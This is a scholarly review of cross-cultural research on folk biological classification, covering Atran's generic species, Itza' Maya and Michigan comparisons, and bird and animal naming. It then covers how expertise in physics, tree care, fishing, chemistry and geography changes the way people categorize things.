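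Ranks involve more than a hierarchy. Chairs fall under furniture and cars fall under vehicles, but nobody draws conclusions from the fact that both are one level below their parent category. Atran thinks people do treat oaks and robins as groups of the same rank, expecting the members of each to share many traits and to breed with one another but not with members of other groups.

He calls the middle rank *generic species* because the biologist's distinction between a genus and a species seldom matters in one place. A genus is a group of closely related species, but a forest often contains only one species from a given genus, and where it contains several, they can be hard to tell apart. Atran, Medin and Ross (2002), in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, point out that Greek and Roman naturalists dealt with only 500 or 600 species, about as many as most folk systems contain. Europeans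 began to separate the two ranks systematically only after explorers brought home thousands of new species. In 1694 Joseph Tournefort introduced the genus as a rank of its own and grouped some 6,000 known species into 600 genera, which were easier to remember.

Atran claims that people everywhere sort almost all local plants and animals into generic species, so someone who meets an unfamiliar tree assumes that it must be *some* kind of tree. He also claims that people credit each kind with an *essence*, a hidden nature that makes its members look and behave as they do. On this account, people consider a tadpole and the frog it becomes the same animal because they share this nature. Four-year-olds in the United States, Mesoamerica and Brazil judge that a calf raised among pigs will still be a cow. Atran's claim about essences concerns what people assume, so it could be true even though biologists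 reject them.

### Comparisons with scientific species

If generic species correspond to real divisions in nature, they should match the species biologists recognize. In 1966 Jared Diamond reported a remarkably good match among the Fore of New Guinea. Ludwig's *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* reports that 85% of the 110 kinds of local bird the Fore distinguished corresponded perfectly to a scientific group. Diamond concluded that the match "reflects the objective reality of the gaps separating sympatric species" (species that live in the same area).

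Later figures were less clear-cut. Among the Tzeltal, 61% of the generic kinds of plant matched a scientific species. For Tzeltal animals, the anthropologist Eugene Hunn's figures ranged from 44% to 92%, depending on the method. Any such count depends on decisions such as whether "bat" is a match when it covers a whole order of mammals.

Folk categories of mushrooms match scientific ones much less closely than those of birds and mammals do. Some of the most noticeable Tzeltal kinds correspond to a single genus or family, but *k'an chay* covers chanterelles, milk caps and hedgehog mushrooms, which do not all belong to one genus or family. *Bol lu'* covers mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown. Studies limited to birds and mammals may therefore make folk and scientific classification look more alike than they are.

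The broader groups also differ more across cultures. The best-known example is the cassowary, a large flightless bird of New Guinea. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer reported that the Karam, who live in the highlands, do not class it as a bird. According to Atran, they treat it as a generic species that belongs to no broader life form, as often happens with plants and animals of special interest to a community. The Karam and zoologists agree that the cassowary is a distinct kind but disagree about what to group it with.

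The cassowary might also stand apart because it looks odd and cannot fly, so this case alone does not show that cultural importance explains the grouping. Maize, which Maya also leave outside every life form, is better evidence because it looks much like other tall grasses.

Some peoples group birds with other animals. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala group them with bats. Wilson and Kemp (2024) note in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* that speakers of Anindilyakwa, on Groote Eylandt in Australia, have no word for birds alone. Their word *wurrajija* covers birds, bats and most kinds of insects.

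### Sorting mammals in Guatemala and Michigan

The names people use for kinds of plants and animals do not show how they would group those kinds. In 1997 López and four colleagues, including Atran and the psychologist Douglas Medin, published a comparison of Itza' Maya elders with students at the University of Michigan. The Itza' live in the Petén rainforest, where the men farm, hunt and tend the forest, while the students had little contact with wild animals. Medin and Atran explain that most Itza' now speak mainly Spanish, and that the researchers deliberately chose people who still spoke Itza' to get a sharp contrast. The results therefore describe two extremes and do not represent Guatemalans and Americans in general.

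*Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes the task. Each participant received cards for the mammals of their own region and grouped the ones that "go together by nature". They then merged their piles into larger ones and split them into smaller ones, which produced a tree of groups within groups. Two mammals counted as similar if they were close together in the tree.

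People within each group largely agreed, but the two groups relied on different features. The students sorted almost entirely by appearance, especially size. Many of the Itza' put spider monkeys, howler monkeys, kinkajous and coatis together because they all climb trees, and separated the otter because it was the only mammal in the set that lived in water.

The wording of the instruction greatly affected how the Itza' grouped animals. In pretests, the researchers had asked them to group animals that were "similar", as they would ask Americans, and got little agreement. Some answers put horses with cows because both carry loads, unlike tapirs. Others put tapirs with cows because people eat both at festivals, unlike horses. The researchers then learned that the Itza' call the horse and the tapir "companions by nature", and adopted that phrase. The new instruction produced trees like those from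 other cultures. With American students, the two instructions gave much the same result.

The researchers sensibly chose the instruction that brought out a taxonomy. The sorting task is therefore good evidence that the Itza' have a taxonomy, but weaker evidence that they use it by default, since the word "similar" led them to think of loads and festivals.

In their 2002 paper, Atran and colleagues compare trees of this kind with the classifications of evolutionary biologists. The correlation averages 0.75 at the level of generic species and about 0.5 when higher levels are included. Squaring these figures shows that the two classifications share about 56% of their variation in the first case and 25% in the second. The averages cover several Maya groups, the Menominee of Wisconsin and other Americans, and organisms from palms to freshwater fish, so they don't describe López's two groups in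 particular.

Some of the mismatches come from appearance, as when the Itza' put swallows and swifts in one generic species. Others reflect danger, as when they group coral snakes with vipers. Usefulness explains less than one might expect. The Itza' name many plants they have no use for. They also consider the horse and the tapir companions, although the horse is tame, the tapir is wild, and of the two they eat only the tapir. Zoologists, too, place both animals in the same order of hoofed mammals.

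### Which rank people generalize from

Berlin thought that generic species were the most important rank for people in traditional societies. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues looked for the most important level of classification for students at Berkeley. In one task, students listed the features that members of a category share, averaging 3 for furniture, 9 for categories such as table, and 10.3 for narrower ones such as kitchen table. The largest increase came between furniture and table, and Rosch called the level of table the *basic level*.

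Rosch found that the basic level for living things consisted of categories like tree and fish. She had expected narrower ones like maple and trout, as Berlin's work suggested. An obvious explanation is that people who know less about nature think in broader categories. If so, the level people find most natural depends on their way of life, as relativists would expect.

*Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997) tested this explanation by asking 12 Itza' participants and 21 young people raised in Michigan to make inferences. The experimenter told them that every member of a category had some unfamiliar property, then asked whether all, some or none of a broader category had it too. For example, an Itza' participant might hear that all black vultures were susceptible to a blood disease called "eta" and have to decide whether other birds were too. The Americans answered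 similar questions about diseases, proteins and enzymes.

Both groups were fairly willing to generalize as far as the generic species, and much less willing to go further. The Americans would often extend a property from red oaks to all oaks, but seldom from oaks to all trees. Whether the broader category lay above the generic species accounted for 37% of the variation in answers among the Itza' and about 20% among the Americans.

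The category participants generalized from made little difference to their confidence. An influential model of inference implied that they should be more confident that a fact holds for all birds after learning that it holds for all vultures than after learning that it holds for red-headed black vultures. The Itza' showed no such effect, and the Americans showed it only in a few comparisons.

The Americans trusted inferences to life forms more than the Itza' did. The Itza' paid some extra attention to narrower kinds of tree, perhaps because they have a long tradition of tending them. They also generalized freely to all fish, probably because they believe water carries disease. But these differences were small compared with the drop above the generic species.

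The American result is more surprising because, in another study, students on a nature walk called 75% of the tree species they saw simply "tree". Yet Americans evidently expect oaks to share hidden properties that trees in general do not, even if they could not pick out an oak.

Atran and colleagues think this expectation comes from a mental faculty specialized for living things, which leads people to assume that each generic species has its own essence. Coley and colleagues, who include Atran and Medin, suggest a simpler explanation for the Americans. English speakers can tell from the names "red oak" and "white oak" that these are kinds of oak, but the name "oak" does not contain the word "tree". Someone who has never looked closely at an oak can therefore learn from the language alone that oaks form an important group.

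The experiment's design makes it hard to dismiss names as an explanation. Nearly every inference up to a generic species was from a longer name to part of that name, such as from "white pine" to "pine". Most of the Itza' names had the same structure, as in *ya'ax tzu'* (green agouti) and *tzu'* (agouti). A better test would use narrow kinds whose names don't contain the broader name, such as "tabby". If people generalized from tabbies to cats as readily as from white pines to pines, names would be a less likely explanation.

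Atran and colleagues reply that people can learn from language where to expect shared properties, but not why to expect them at all. That seems right, but the expectation need not be limited to living things. Medin and Atran themselves acknowledge that people may, in a weak sense, attribute essences to everything they have a category for.

### Diverse examples and the spread of disease

Suppose wolves and deer on an island have one disease, while wolves and coyotes have another. When asked which disease all the other mammals there are more likely to have, most American students choose the one shared by wolves and deer. Wolves and deer differ more from each other than wolves and coyotes do, so together they resemble a wider range of mammals. Psychologists call this preference for the more varied pair the *diversity effect*.

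López and colleagues gave each participant four problems of this kind, using the sorting results to decide which pairs were more diverse. Coley and colleagues report that the Michigan students chose the more diverse pair 96% of the time, while the Itza' chose it 35% of the time, reliably less often than they would have by guessing.

The Itza' had no trouble with hypothetical questions, since they answered other problems about imaginary diseases much as the students did. They also understood the value of a varied sample. When they imagined buying several bags of corn and checking only two cobs, they preferred to take the cobs from different bags.

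The Itza' participants' explanations suggest that they were thinking about how a disease would spread. One woman, choosing between a disease of rats and mice and a disease of tapirs and squirrels, picked the disease of rats and mice, the less diverse pair. She said that rats and mice are close companions and could catch it from each other, while tapirs and squirrels had probably needed something else to infect them, such as a biting bat. A disease that needs a bat may not reach many other animals. In a later study about palms, Itza' participants again reasoned about causes, for example that a tall palm can affect a short one more easily than the reverse.

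The researchers had meant the disease to be a "blank" property, so that participants would know nothing about it except which animals had it. But the Itza' could draw on what they knew about how animals in the forest meet. These problems have no obviously correct answer, and someone with that knowledge has good reason to use it. The students may have relied on diversity partly because they had little other relevant knowledge.

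Coley and colleagues also consider the explanation that the Itza' know so much about individual species that "mammal" is not a very useful category to them. Consistent with this, the students sorted their animals into a few large groups more often than the Itza' did. Researchers could help to separate the two explanations by asking about a property that cannot spread, such as the shape of a bone. If the Itza' then preferred diverse examples, the earlier result would have come from asking about a disease.

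The elders and the students also differed in age, schooling and language, so the comparison cannot show whether culture or knowledge caused the difference. Later researchers took up this question by studying American tree experts.

### Appearance and ancestry in bird names

Folk and scientific classifications may agree because both reflect evolutionary relationships, or because folk classifiers and scientists see animals in the same way. These explanations are hard to separate because related animals usually look alike. Wilson and Kemp tried to separate them using bird names from three unrelated languages: Anindilyakwa, Tlingit (southeast Alaska) and Zapotec (Oaxaca, Mexico).

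The first comparison used a 1974 checklist of the world's birds, whose compilers relied mainly on how birds look and behave. In Anindilyakwa, 71% of the generic categories matched a group in the checklist perfectly, as did 75% in Zapotec and 88% in Tlingit. An updated checklist from 2023, which takes account of genetic research, produced about the same share of perfect matches.

Wilson and Kemp then tried to predict whether each pair of birds in each language had the same name. They used the distance between the birds in each checklist, their distance in a modern evolutionary tree, and a rough measure of how different they look. This last measure combines eleven traits, including body mass, tail length and beak dimensions, from AVONET, a database of body measurements for all living bird species.

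The 1974 checklist was the best single predictor of shared names in all three languages. The body measurements alone predicted shared names better than the evolutionary tree did, and adding the measurements to the checklist improved its predictions considerably. For example, Anindilyakwa speakers call both the little eagle and the whistling kite *yukwurrijija*, although the checklist puts them in different families. The model gave the two birds a 39% chance of sharing a name from the checklist alone, and 66% with the body measurements added.

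Wilson and Kemp conclude that human perception explains much of the agreement between folk and scientific classification, and that this agreement has declined as biologists have turned to features people can't see. Their argument is persuasive but limited. Evolution is the main reason that birds come in visibly distinct types, so the structure of the world could also explain much of the agreement. The measure of appearance is also crude because it leaves out color, and nobody asked speakers of the three languages which birds looked alike to them.

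### How institutions stabilize the word "animal"

Speakers of one language can also disagree about its broader categories. *The Evolution of Inclusive Folk-Biological Labels and the Cultural Maintenance of Meaning* (Hong, 2023) studied this in 23 ethnolinguistic groups in southwest China. Between 10 and 25 people in each group looked at pictures of local animals and said whether each belonged to various categories, including the broadest their language had a word for.

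Everyone agreed on the names of the generic species, but in every language except Mandarin, people disagreed about what the broadest word covered. Among the Yi of one town in Sichuan, 42% thought that *nibuhibu* covered all the animals in the pictures. Another 33% included mammals and birds but left out bugs and similar small creatures, and 25% included only mammals. Nobody included bugs but left out birds, so people extended the word in the same order, starting with large four-legged animals.

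Hong's explanation is that everyday talk gives people few chances to learn such a word precisely. Villagers talk about bears and about spiders, but hardly ever about what the two have in common. A biology teacher who says that cats, sparrows and ants are all animals makes clear what the word covers, and many people told Hong that they had learned the Mandarin word *dongwu* at school.

Religion can have the same effect. Missionaries who came to the Lisu people of Fugong County in the 1920s coined the word *huashihuazhi*, literally "all kinds of meat", to mean animals in general. Hong found that 18 of 22 people in Fugong knew the word, and 14 of them took it to cover all animals. In a less religious Lisu town about 130 kilometers away, only 2 of 18 people had heard of it.

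The Lisu comparison shows that a church can spread a new word and give it a fairly uniform meaning. It is weaker evidence that institutions stabilize words a community already has. The evidence about schools is also indirect, because Mandarin differs from the other languages in many ways, and people with more schooling did not interpret the broad words in their own languages more inclusively. Hong acknowledges that the samples were small and not random.

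Chinese texts show that the meanings of such words can shift even in a literate society. Erya, a dictionary from the fourth to second centuries BC, lists *chong*, meaning bugs and similar creatures, as one of seven broad kinds of living thing. But a slightly later text attributed to Confucius's followers divides *chong* into creatures with feathers, fur, shells, scales or bare skin, and includes human beings in the last group.

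People without a stable word for animals probably still have the concept, since eight-month-old infants distinguish animals from other objects. But speakers who agree on every fact about earthworms may still disagree about whether an earthworm is a *nibuhibu*.

### Gaps in nature, habits of mind and local interests

Diamond explained the agreement at the level of generic species by saying that nature itself is divided at that level. The jaguar, for example, differs from every other cat in the Americas in shape, behavior, ancestry and ecological role, as Ludwig and Weiskopf (2019) point out in *Ethnoontology*. A hunter who watches how it moves and a biologist who sequences its genes will therefore arrive at the same category. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that many human and artificial minds will converge on similar concepts, extends this idea beyond people.

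Gaps in nature cannot explain everything, however. The students in Michigan had never examined most of the gaps between tree species, yet they expected important properties to differ across them. The specialized faculty Atran proposes would explain this, and why people everywhere arrange living things in ranks. Supporters also cite patients whose brain damage left them unable to name living things. In *Folkbiology in Endangered Languages*, Stringer describes one who could not name a camel or a buttercup but could still describe a flashlight and a compass.

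Such cases suggest that the brain handles living things somewhat differently, but not necessarily that it evolved a system for classifying them. Many living things may be harder to tell apart by sight than tools are. Medin and Atran also regard the evolutionary part of the argument as a source of hypotheses, not an explanation. The naming patterns that Coley and colleagues describe could account for much of what the students did. So far, it seems fairly likely that people share some expectations about living kinds, but much less clear that they have a faculty devoted to them.

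Local interests explain many of the finer distinctions. The Tzeltal have little interest in butterflies and moths but name many kinds of caterpillar, because some are good to eat and others attack crops. The Itza' distinguish "red" from "white" mahogany, although the two do not differ in redness. They prefer the red kind for its deeper grain, and Atran thinks they call it red because Lowland Maya traditionally associate that color with the east wind, which brings rain and bounty.

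Some folk categories that biologists reject are more than mere conveniences. Ludwig discusses the Itza' category of birds and bats, which typically share light bones, a high metabolism, similar enemies and a diet of fruit and insects. They also scatter seeds. Many philosophers would still call the category unnatural because it seems to rest on one superficial feature, flight. Grouping bats with birds rather than with tapirs can teach someone more about how a forest regrows, although grouping them with mammals is better for learning how they nurse their young.

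### Partly overlapping ontologies

Ludwig and Weiskopf use the word *ontology* to mean the way a group of people organizes the world, including the kinds of things they recognize and the relations between them. Ludwig proposes that the ontologies of different peoples partly overlap. The overlap lets a hunter and a conservation scientist discuss the same species, while the rest reflects what each needs to know.

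Ludwig and Weiskopf explain the overlap by how much a category depends on people's purposes. Some categories, such as the jaguar, are *bottlenecks*, which people with very different aims will all find useful. Others are useful only for particular aims. A farmer who classifies soils by which crops will grow in them has no reason to use the same categories as a soil scientist. Most categories fall somewhere between these extremes.

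The view that ontologies partly overlap fits the evidence better than the claim that they are all alike or that they are incomparable. Stringer likewise considers the choice between universalism and relativism a false one, since people can perceive the same kinds while their words for them carry different meanings. But almost any pattern of agreement could count as partial overlap, so the account is informative only if it predicts where the overlap will be. Bottlenecks should be most common where many properties occur together, as they do in large animals, and rarer among mushrooms and soils. The field comparisons broadly support this prediction.

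Even concepts of familiar kinds overlap only partly when people have to extend them to something new. European colonists in the Americas called maize "Indian corn", treating it as a kind of wheat, while Maya called the Europeans' wheat "Castilian maize". Both peoples sensibly classed the new plant with the most similar one they knew, and each used its own crop as the standard. When the Spaniards brought horses, the Itza' classed them as a kind of tapir. The Itza' now call the horse *tzimin* and the tapir "forest *tzimin*".

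## How expertise changes classification

The Itza' elders and the Michigan students differed in both culture and knowledge of animals. To separate the effects of the two, researchers have compared people who share a country and a language but differ in training. Training could add finer distinctions to a person's conceptual scheme, replace the scheme, or add a second one that the person uses for some purposes while keeping the first for others.

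Some evidence clearly shows that expertise refines categories. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that dog experts and bird experts listed more specific features for animals in their own field than for animals outside it. As Coley and colleagues note, this fits the idea that a person's basic level can become narrower with experience, so that a birdwatcher uses "sparrow" the way most people use "bird". But the birdwatcher still agrees with everyone else that sparrows are birds. It is harder to say what has happened when training leads people to group things differently.

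### Physics problems

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics and eight advanced doctoral students to sort 24 textbook problems. Participants grouped the problems they would solve in similar ways, without pencil and paper.

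The undergraduates and the doctoral students both averaged between eight and nine piles, and both made nearly the same piles when they sorted the cards a second time. But they grouped the problems differently. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired problems that had no obvious resemblance but that a physicist would solve with the same law, such as the conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer over their first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

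Chi and colleagues describe this as a difference between *surface features*, such as springs and pulleys, and *deep structure*, the physical law that applies. To test this, they wrote 20 new problems in which the same objects appeared but different laws applied. Two were identical except for the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems by their objects, while a physics professor sorted all but one by the law the researchers intended. A fourth-year physics student fell in between, and divided the problems about forces into groups by the objects in them.

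When eight novices and eight experts circled the words that helped them judge a physics problem's difficulty, they mostly chose the same words, so the experts' categories did not come from reading different parts of the problem. But in another task, two physicists drew conclusions from the wording that two novices almost never drew, such as that a problem compares the situation before and after an event, or that no outside force acts. Physicists learn to treat these conclusions as basic features when they classify problems.

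The samples were tiny, however, and the follow-up studies mostly relied on one or two people at each level of skill. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, repeated the sorting task with three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. They found that graduate students and beginners in the calculus-based course overlapped substantially in how many of their categories counted as good. Beginners in that course also did better than those in an algebra-based course, although the two covered almost the same physics.

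Mason and Singh could not repeat the original study exactly because they could identify only seven of its problems. Those seven were, on average, harder to categorize than the new ones, which may explain part of the difference. Still, their results suggest that the eight volunteers in the original study were not typical of beginners. The original experts also did not ignore surface features entirely, since two of the eight had a category for springs.

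The instructions also make the results hard to interpret, because grouping problems by how one would solve them partly tests whether one can solve them. A student who groups pulley problems together may know that the pulleys are not what matters but be unable to say which law applies. The study therefore shows that training gives people a new way to group problems, but not that physicists lose the old one.

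A smaller part of the study suggests that experts keep the novice's knowledge of a problem's physical details. Chi and colleagues gave people three minutes to say everything they could about problems involving an inclined plane. A novice talked about the angle of the plane, the mass of the block and the friction between them, and mentioned the conservation of energy only at the end. An expert began with the laws that might apply and the conditions for using each, then described much the same physical details as the novice.

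### How tree experts sort and reason

Experts have an obvious reason to agree about a physics problem, because it has a correct solution, but trees pose no single problem to solve, and people work with them for different reasons. In 1997 Medin and three colleagues published a study of 24 tree experts from the Chicago area: five taxonomists, who mainly did research and teaching; nine landscapers; and ten parks maintenance workers, who planted, pruned and removed trees.

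In the task described in *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000), each expert received cards naming 48 kinds of tree and grouped those that "go together by nature". The experts then merged and split the piles, as the Itza' and the students had done with mammals. Most of the experts' groups were botanical, and the experts agreed well enough for the researchers to treat them as sharing a classification. The taxonomists' sorts were almost identical to the scientific classification, with a correlation of 0.97.

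The differences matched people's jobs. Landscapers made the most use-based groups, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main practical group was "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of care. The taxonomists made no practical groups.

When reasoning about unfamiliar properties of trees, the landscapers relied on botanical relationships rather than the practical groups they had used for sorting, so their sorting would have been a poor basis for predicting their inferences. The maintenance workers organized trees in much the same way for both tasks.

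Coley and colleagues report early results from problems about disease. In one problem, participants compared a disease of eastern white pines and weeping willows with a disease of white birches and river birches, and judged which was likely to affect more other kinds of tree. The pine and the willow are the more diverse pair, so most students would presumably choose their disease. Across such problems, taxonomists chose the more diverse pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71%, and maintenance workers only 27%. The Itza' had also usually chosen the less diverse pair, which made them more similar to the maintenance workers than to any other group of Americans.

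Almost all the maintenance workers chose the birches in this problem. They often argued that birches catch diseases easily and that people plant so many of them that a disease would have many chances to spread. A few argued, as the Itza' had about palms, that big trees affect small ones more easily.

These results show that neither nationality nor knowledge of trees can explain the Itza' answers on its own, since some American tree experts preferred diverse examples and others did not. Schooling did not seem to matter either, since experts with college degrees chose the diverse pair no more reliably than those without. Coley and colleagues speculate that the answers depend on how people learn about trees. Maintenance workers and the Itza' learn mainly from experience and from the people around them, while taxonomists and many landscapers study trees more formally.

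The work itself may be a simpler explanation, since people who regularly remove diseased trees have good reason to think about how disease spreads. Maintenance workers could also reason the other way when a problem suggested it. For example, in choosing between a disease of silver maples and a disease of Kentucky coffee trees, they might favor the maples because there are more kinds of maple.

In *Expertise and category-based induction*, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) gave three reasoning tasks to the same three kinds of tree expert. Overall, the experts relied much less than students do on how typical or diverse the examples were. They thought more about how a disease would spread and whether it would affect close relatives of the trees that already had it. Theories of inference based on students therefore describe these experts poorly, even though most of them would place the trees in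 much the same botanical groups.

### What makes a good example of a tree

Psychologists had long assumed that the best examples of a natural category are its most average members. On this view, a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin because it has more in common with other birds. Lynch and colleagues tested the assumption by asking the 24 experts and 20 students at Northwestern University to rate the same 48 trees as examples of the category "tree" on a seven-point scale.

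They compared the ratings with how similar each tree was to the others, how familiar it was, how tall it grows and how common it was along local streets. They also measured each tree's "weediness" by counting how many experts had put it in a pile of weed trees. Here are some of the results, with rank 1 for the best example and 48 for the worst.

| Tree | Experts' rank | Students' rank | Typical height (feet) | Experts who called it a weed |
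|---|---|---|---|---|
| White oak | 1 | 5 | 65 | 0 |
| Green ash | 10 | 36 | 55 | 0 |
| Siberian elm | 33 | 15 | 60 | 11 |
| Tree of heaven | 41 | 43 | 50 | 14 |
| Amur maple | 46 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

The experts rated tall trees, rather than average ones, as the best examples, and short or weedy trees as the worst. With the other measures held constant, their ratings correlated at 0.54 with height and −0.59 with weediness. The correlation with average similarity was weaker, at 0.35. For the students, familiarity was the only reliable predictor, with a correlation of 0.88.

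The two groups' rankings could differ widely, as they did for the Amur maple. Few of the students had heard of it, but they ranked it first, probably because they could tell from its name that it was a maple. The experts knew it was a small tree and ranked it third from last.

Here too, the experts' ratings differed by job. The maintenance workers' ratings depended mostly on weediness, while the landscapers' and taxonomists' ratings depended on both height and weediness. But overall ratings were fairly similar across jobs, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.81.

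The taxonomists made no pile of weed trees when they sorted the cards, yet they rated weedy trees as poor examples. They evidently knew both how trees are related botanically and which ones are a nuisance, and used each kind of knowledge for a different task. But there were only five taxonomists, and some experts may have taken "good example of a tree" to mean "good tree". If so, the ratings partly measure which trees the experts approve of. The comparison with students is also uneven, because the students knew too little about the trees to sort them, so Lynch and colleagues had to use scientific classification as a stand-in for the students' sense of similarity.

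### Bird and fish experts from different cultures

Lynch and colleagues recount that Atran had found a similar pattern among the Itza'. From 104 pictures of Central American birds, Michigan students picked small perching birds such as sparrows as the "true" birds. The Itza' picked turkeys and related birds, although these are quite unlike most other birds. They explained that the wild turkey is very beautiful and has tasty meat.

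In 2002 several of the same researchers published a study designed to separate the effects of culture and knowledge. They compared American bird experts, American students and ordinary Itza' Maya, using one set of birds from North America and another from Central America. The American experts should have resembled the American students if culture mattered most, and the Itza' if knowledge did.

All three groups sorted the birds in broadly similar ways, which fits universalism. But the American experts' groupings were closer to those of the Itza' than to those of the American students, even though the experts shared a language and a culture with the students and had learned about birds in a very different way from the Itza'. Perhaps anyone who pays close attention to birds for years will notice much the same differences between them.

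The groups differed more in their reasoning. Only the students mostly based their inferences on similarity between kinds, as psychologists' models predicted. The Itza' usually reasoned about causes and ecology, and the American experts used a mixture of strategies. American and Itza' participants also reasoned very differently about songbirds, which have a different role in each culture. Knowledge therefore made people from different cultures more alike, but they still disagreed about which birds mattered.

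The bird experts and the Itza' still lived in different places and dealt with different birds. Medin and other colleagues compared more closely matched groups in Wisconsin. They studied experienced fishers from the Menominee, a Native American people, and from the majority culture. The two groups live in the same area and fish in much the same ways, so if only expertise mattered, they should have classified fish alike.

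Results published in 2006 showed that majority-culture and Menominee fish experts classified fish differently. The majority-culture experts tended to sort fish by biological kind or by their value to fishers, while the Menominee experts were more likely to sort them by ecology, such as by where they live. When asked how one species affects another, the majority-culture experts tended to think of adult fish, and so of a big predator eating a smaller fish. The Menominee experts more often considered the whole life cycle, in which the smaller species may eat the predator's young. They also reported more relationships in which one species helps another.

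Further experiments suggested that the majority-culture experts knew about most of these relationships too. The difference between the groups largely disappeared when people had more time to answer. Culture seems to have affected which parts of their knowledge came to mind first. This supports a mild form of relativism, because people can share facts and skills and still organize them differently. A quick sorting task may therefore exaggerate how much two groups disagree.

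### Chemists and the word "water"

Anybody can learn to notice the visible features of trees and fish. Chemists' expertise is different because it concerns composition, which nobody can see. If people think that water has an essence, the obvious candidate is H₂O, and chemists should be the most inclined to apply the word "water" by that standard.

In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt tested whether H₂O content determines what ordinary speakers call water. American students estimated that most of the liquids they called water contained 89% H₂O or less. They thought H₂O was also the main ingredient of most similar liquids that they did not call water. The two sets of estimates overlapped so much that no cutoff could explain how people used the word. Malt concluded that a liquid's role in human life matters more, but acknowledged that chemists might think differently.

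Three decades later, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, which reports five experiments on chemists and laypeople in Italy. To build a list of liquids, they first asked 17 people to name kinds of water. Four named white spirit, a paint thinner called *acquaragia* in Italian, where *acqua* means water. The researchers removed answers like this and ended up with 47 waters, such as river water and mineral water, and 47 other liquids, such as tea and juice.

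In the first experiment, about 23 people from each group estimated how much H₂O was in the liquids on each list. Laypeople's estimates averaged 69% for the waters and 51% for the other liquids, while chemists' averaged 96% and 68%. The chemists were more accurate about the other liquids, which contain about 76% H₂O on average. Mazzuca and colleagues had suggested that chemists with a stricter concept of water might put most of these liquids below 50%. But a chemist knows that tea is mostly H₂O, whatever they call it, so this task could not reveal much about their concept of water.

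In the second experiment, other participants rated how typical each water was, how central it was to human life, or how often they came across it. Waters rated more central to human life were also rated more typical, with a correlation of 0.87 among laypeople and 0.80 among chemists. The amount of H₂O had no detectable relationship with laypeople's typicality ratings. Among chemists, including it raised the share of variation in typicality that could be predicted from 65% to 67%, but the statistical evidence for this small improvement is borderline.

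For the third experiment, 20 chemists and 20 laypeople rated the similarity of all 190 pairs of 20 waters. The two groups' ratings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.84. Both groups put dirty waters such as pond water and puddle water together, and everyday waters such as tap water and mineral water together. But the chemists put swimming pool water, salt water and sulfuric water in a separate category. The substances added to these waters, chlorine, salt and sulfur, are the easiest to name. Laypeople put salt water and sulfuric water with the everyday waters, and swimming pool water with distilled water and water for car radiators.

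The fourth experiment gives the clearest evidence of a difference between laypeople and chemists. The researchers asked 48 laypeople and 62 chemists whether they would accept sentences such as "X is a type of water" and "X is only partly water". The groups gave similar answers about what was a type of water, but chemists were more willing to say that a liquid was only partly water, even when it was on the list of waters. A second version, with new participants and the phrase "mostly, but not entirely, water", produced the same pattern.

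At the end of each experiment, participants also rated how abstract "water" and "H₂O" were, and these ratings made up the fifth experiment. The 276 laypeople rated "H₂O" as more abstract than "water", while the 277 chemists' ratings showed no reliable difference.

Mazzuca and colleagues conclude that expertise subtly changes the concept of water. Chemists may instead have the ordinary concept but take "partly water" to refer to chemical composition. The philosophers Michael Devitt and Brian Porter have proposed a similar explanation. On their view, chemists regularly use "water" in one sense at work and another with everyone else, whereas laypeople have only the everyday sense.

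Mazzuca and colleagues cite a study in which laypeople judged natural kinds more by their superficial properties in a legal context and more by their deep structure in a scientific one. If laypeople are that flexible, chemists differ from them mainly in how readily they think of composition. The chemists were also more educated on average than the laypeople, and more of them had doctorates, so a comparison with historians or engineers of similar education would show more clearly whether training in chemistry made the difference.

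### Little effect of expertise in geography

*The geo domain* (Falcinelli, Fini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 50 articles on concepts of places, reports that the few direct comparisons of experts and non-experts have found little difference. Expertise might be expected to have more effect in geography, because nature does not mark exactly where a hill ends and a mountain begins, and people might therefore depend more on what they have learned.

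In one study, Greek geography experts and non-experts listed examples of categories such as "a kind of geographic feature" or "something that could be portrayed on a map". The wording of the question changed what people listed, but expertise had no substantial effect. In another study, English and German speakers rated 25 concepts of bodies of water by the senses, movements and emotions they associated with them. Experts and laypeople gave broadly similar ratings.

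These results are a reason not to assume that training changes every aspect of a concept. However, neither task was well suited to detecting a change in classification. A geographer and a tourist may both think of mountains first when asked for a geographic feature, and feel much the same about lakes, even if they would sort landforms very differently. Some results from the tasks that chemists and laypeople shared also showed almost no difference between the two groups. A researcher who had asked only what counts as a type of water would have reported that expertise has no effect.

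Falcinelli and colleagues also describe a study in the Madidi region of Bolivia, where local people distinguished more and finer categories of vegetation than the standard scientific classification does. People often expect the opposite when science is compared with common sense. But the study compares two bodies of knowledge rather than experts with novices, and the local people could fairly claim to be the experts.

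### Whether training replaces a scheme or adds another

The idea that training replaces one scheme with another has the least support. If it were true, physicists would no longer group problems by their objects, taxonomists would think about trees only in botanical terms, and chemists would refuse to call river water "water", but none of this seems to happen. Refinement explains the birdwatcher's finer categories, but not why a landscaper groups two unrelated species together as street trees and then treats them as unrelated when reasoning about an unfamiliar property.

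The best explanation is that training often adds a second scheme and that the task affects which one people use. The two schemes are probably not completely separate, because chemists' knowledge of what is dissolved in water slightly affected their similarity judgments even though nobody had asked them about chemistry. The maintenance workers, who organized trees in much the same way whatever the task, may have had a single scheme that their work had reshaped.

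Most of this research compares different people at one point in time, so it cannot show how each person's classification changed as they learned. People who become taxonomists may have had an unusual interest in how plants are related long before their training. A stronger test would follow students from their first course into working life and ask them to sort the same things first without a stated purpose and then for a practical or scientific one. If training adds a scheme, the students should still be able to produce something like their old groupings once they are experienced, when the purpose calls for them.

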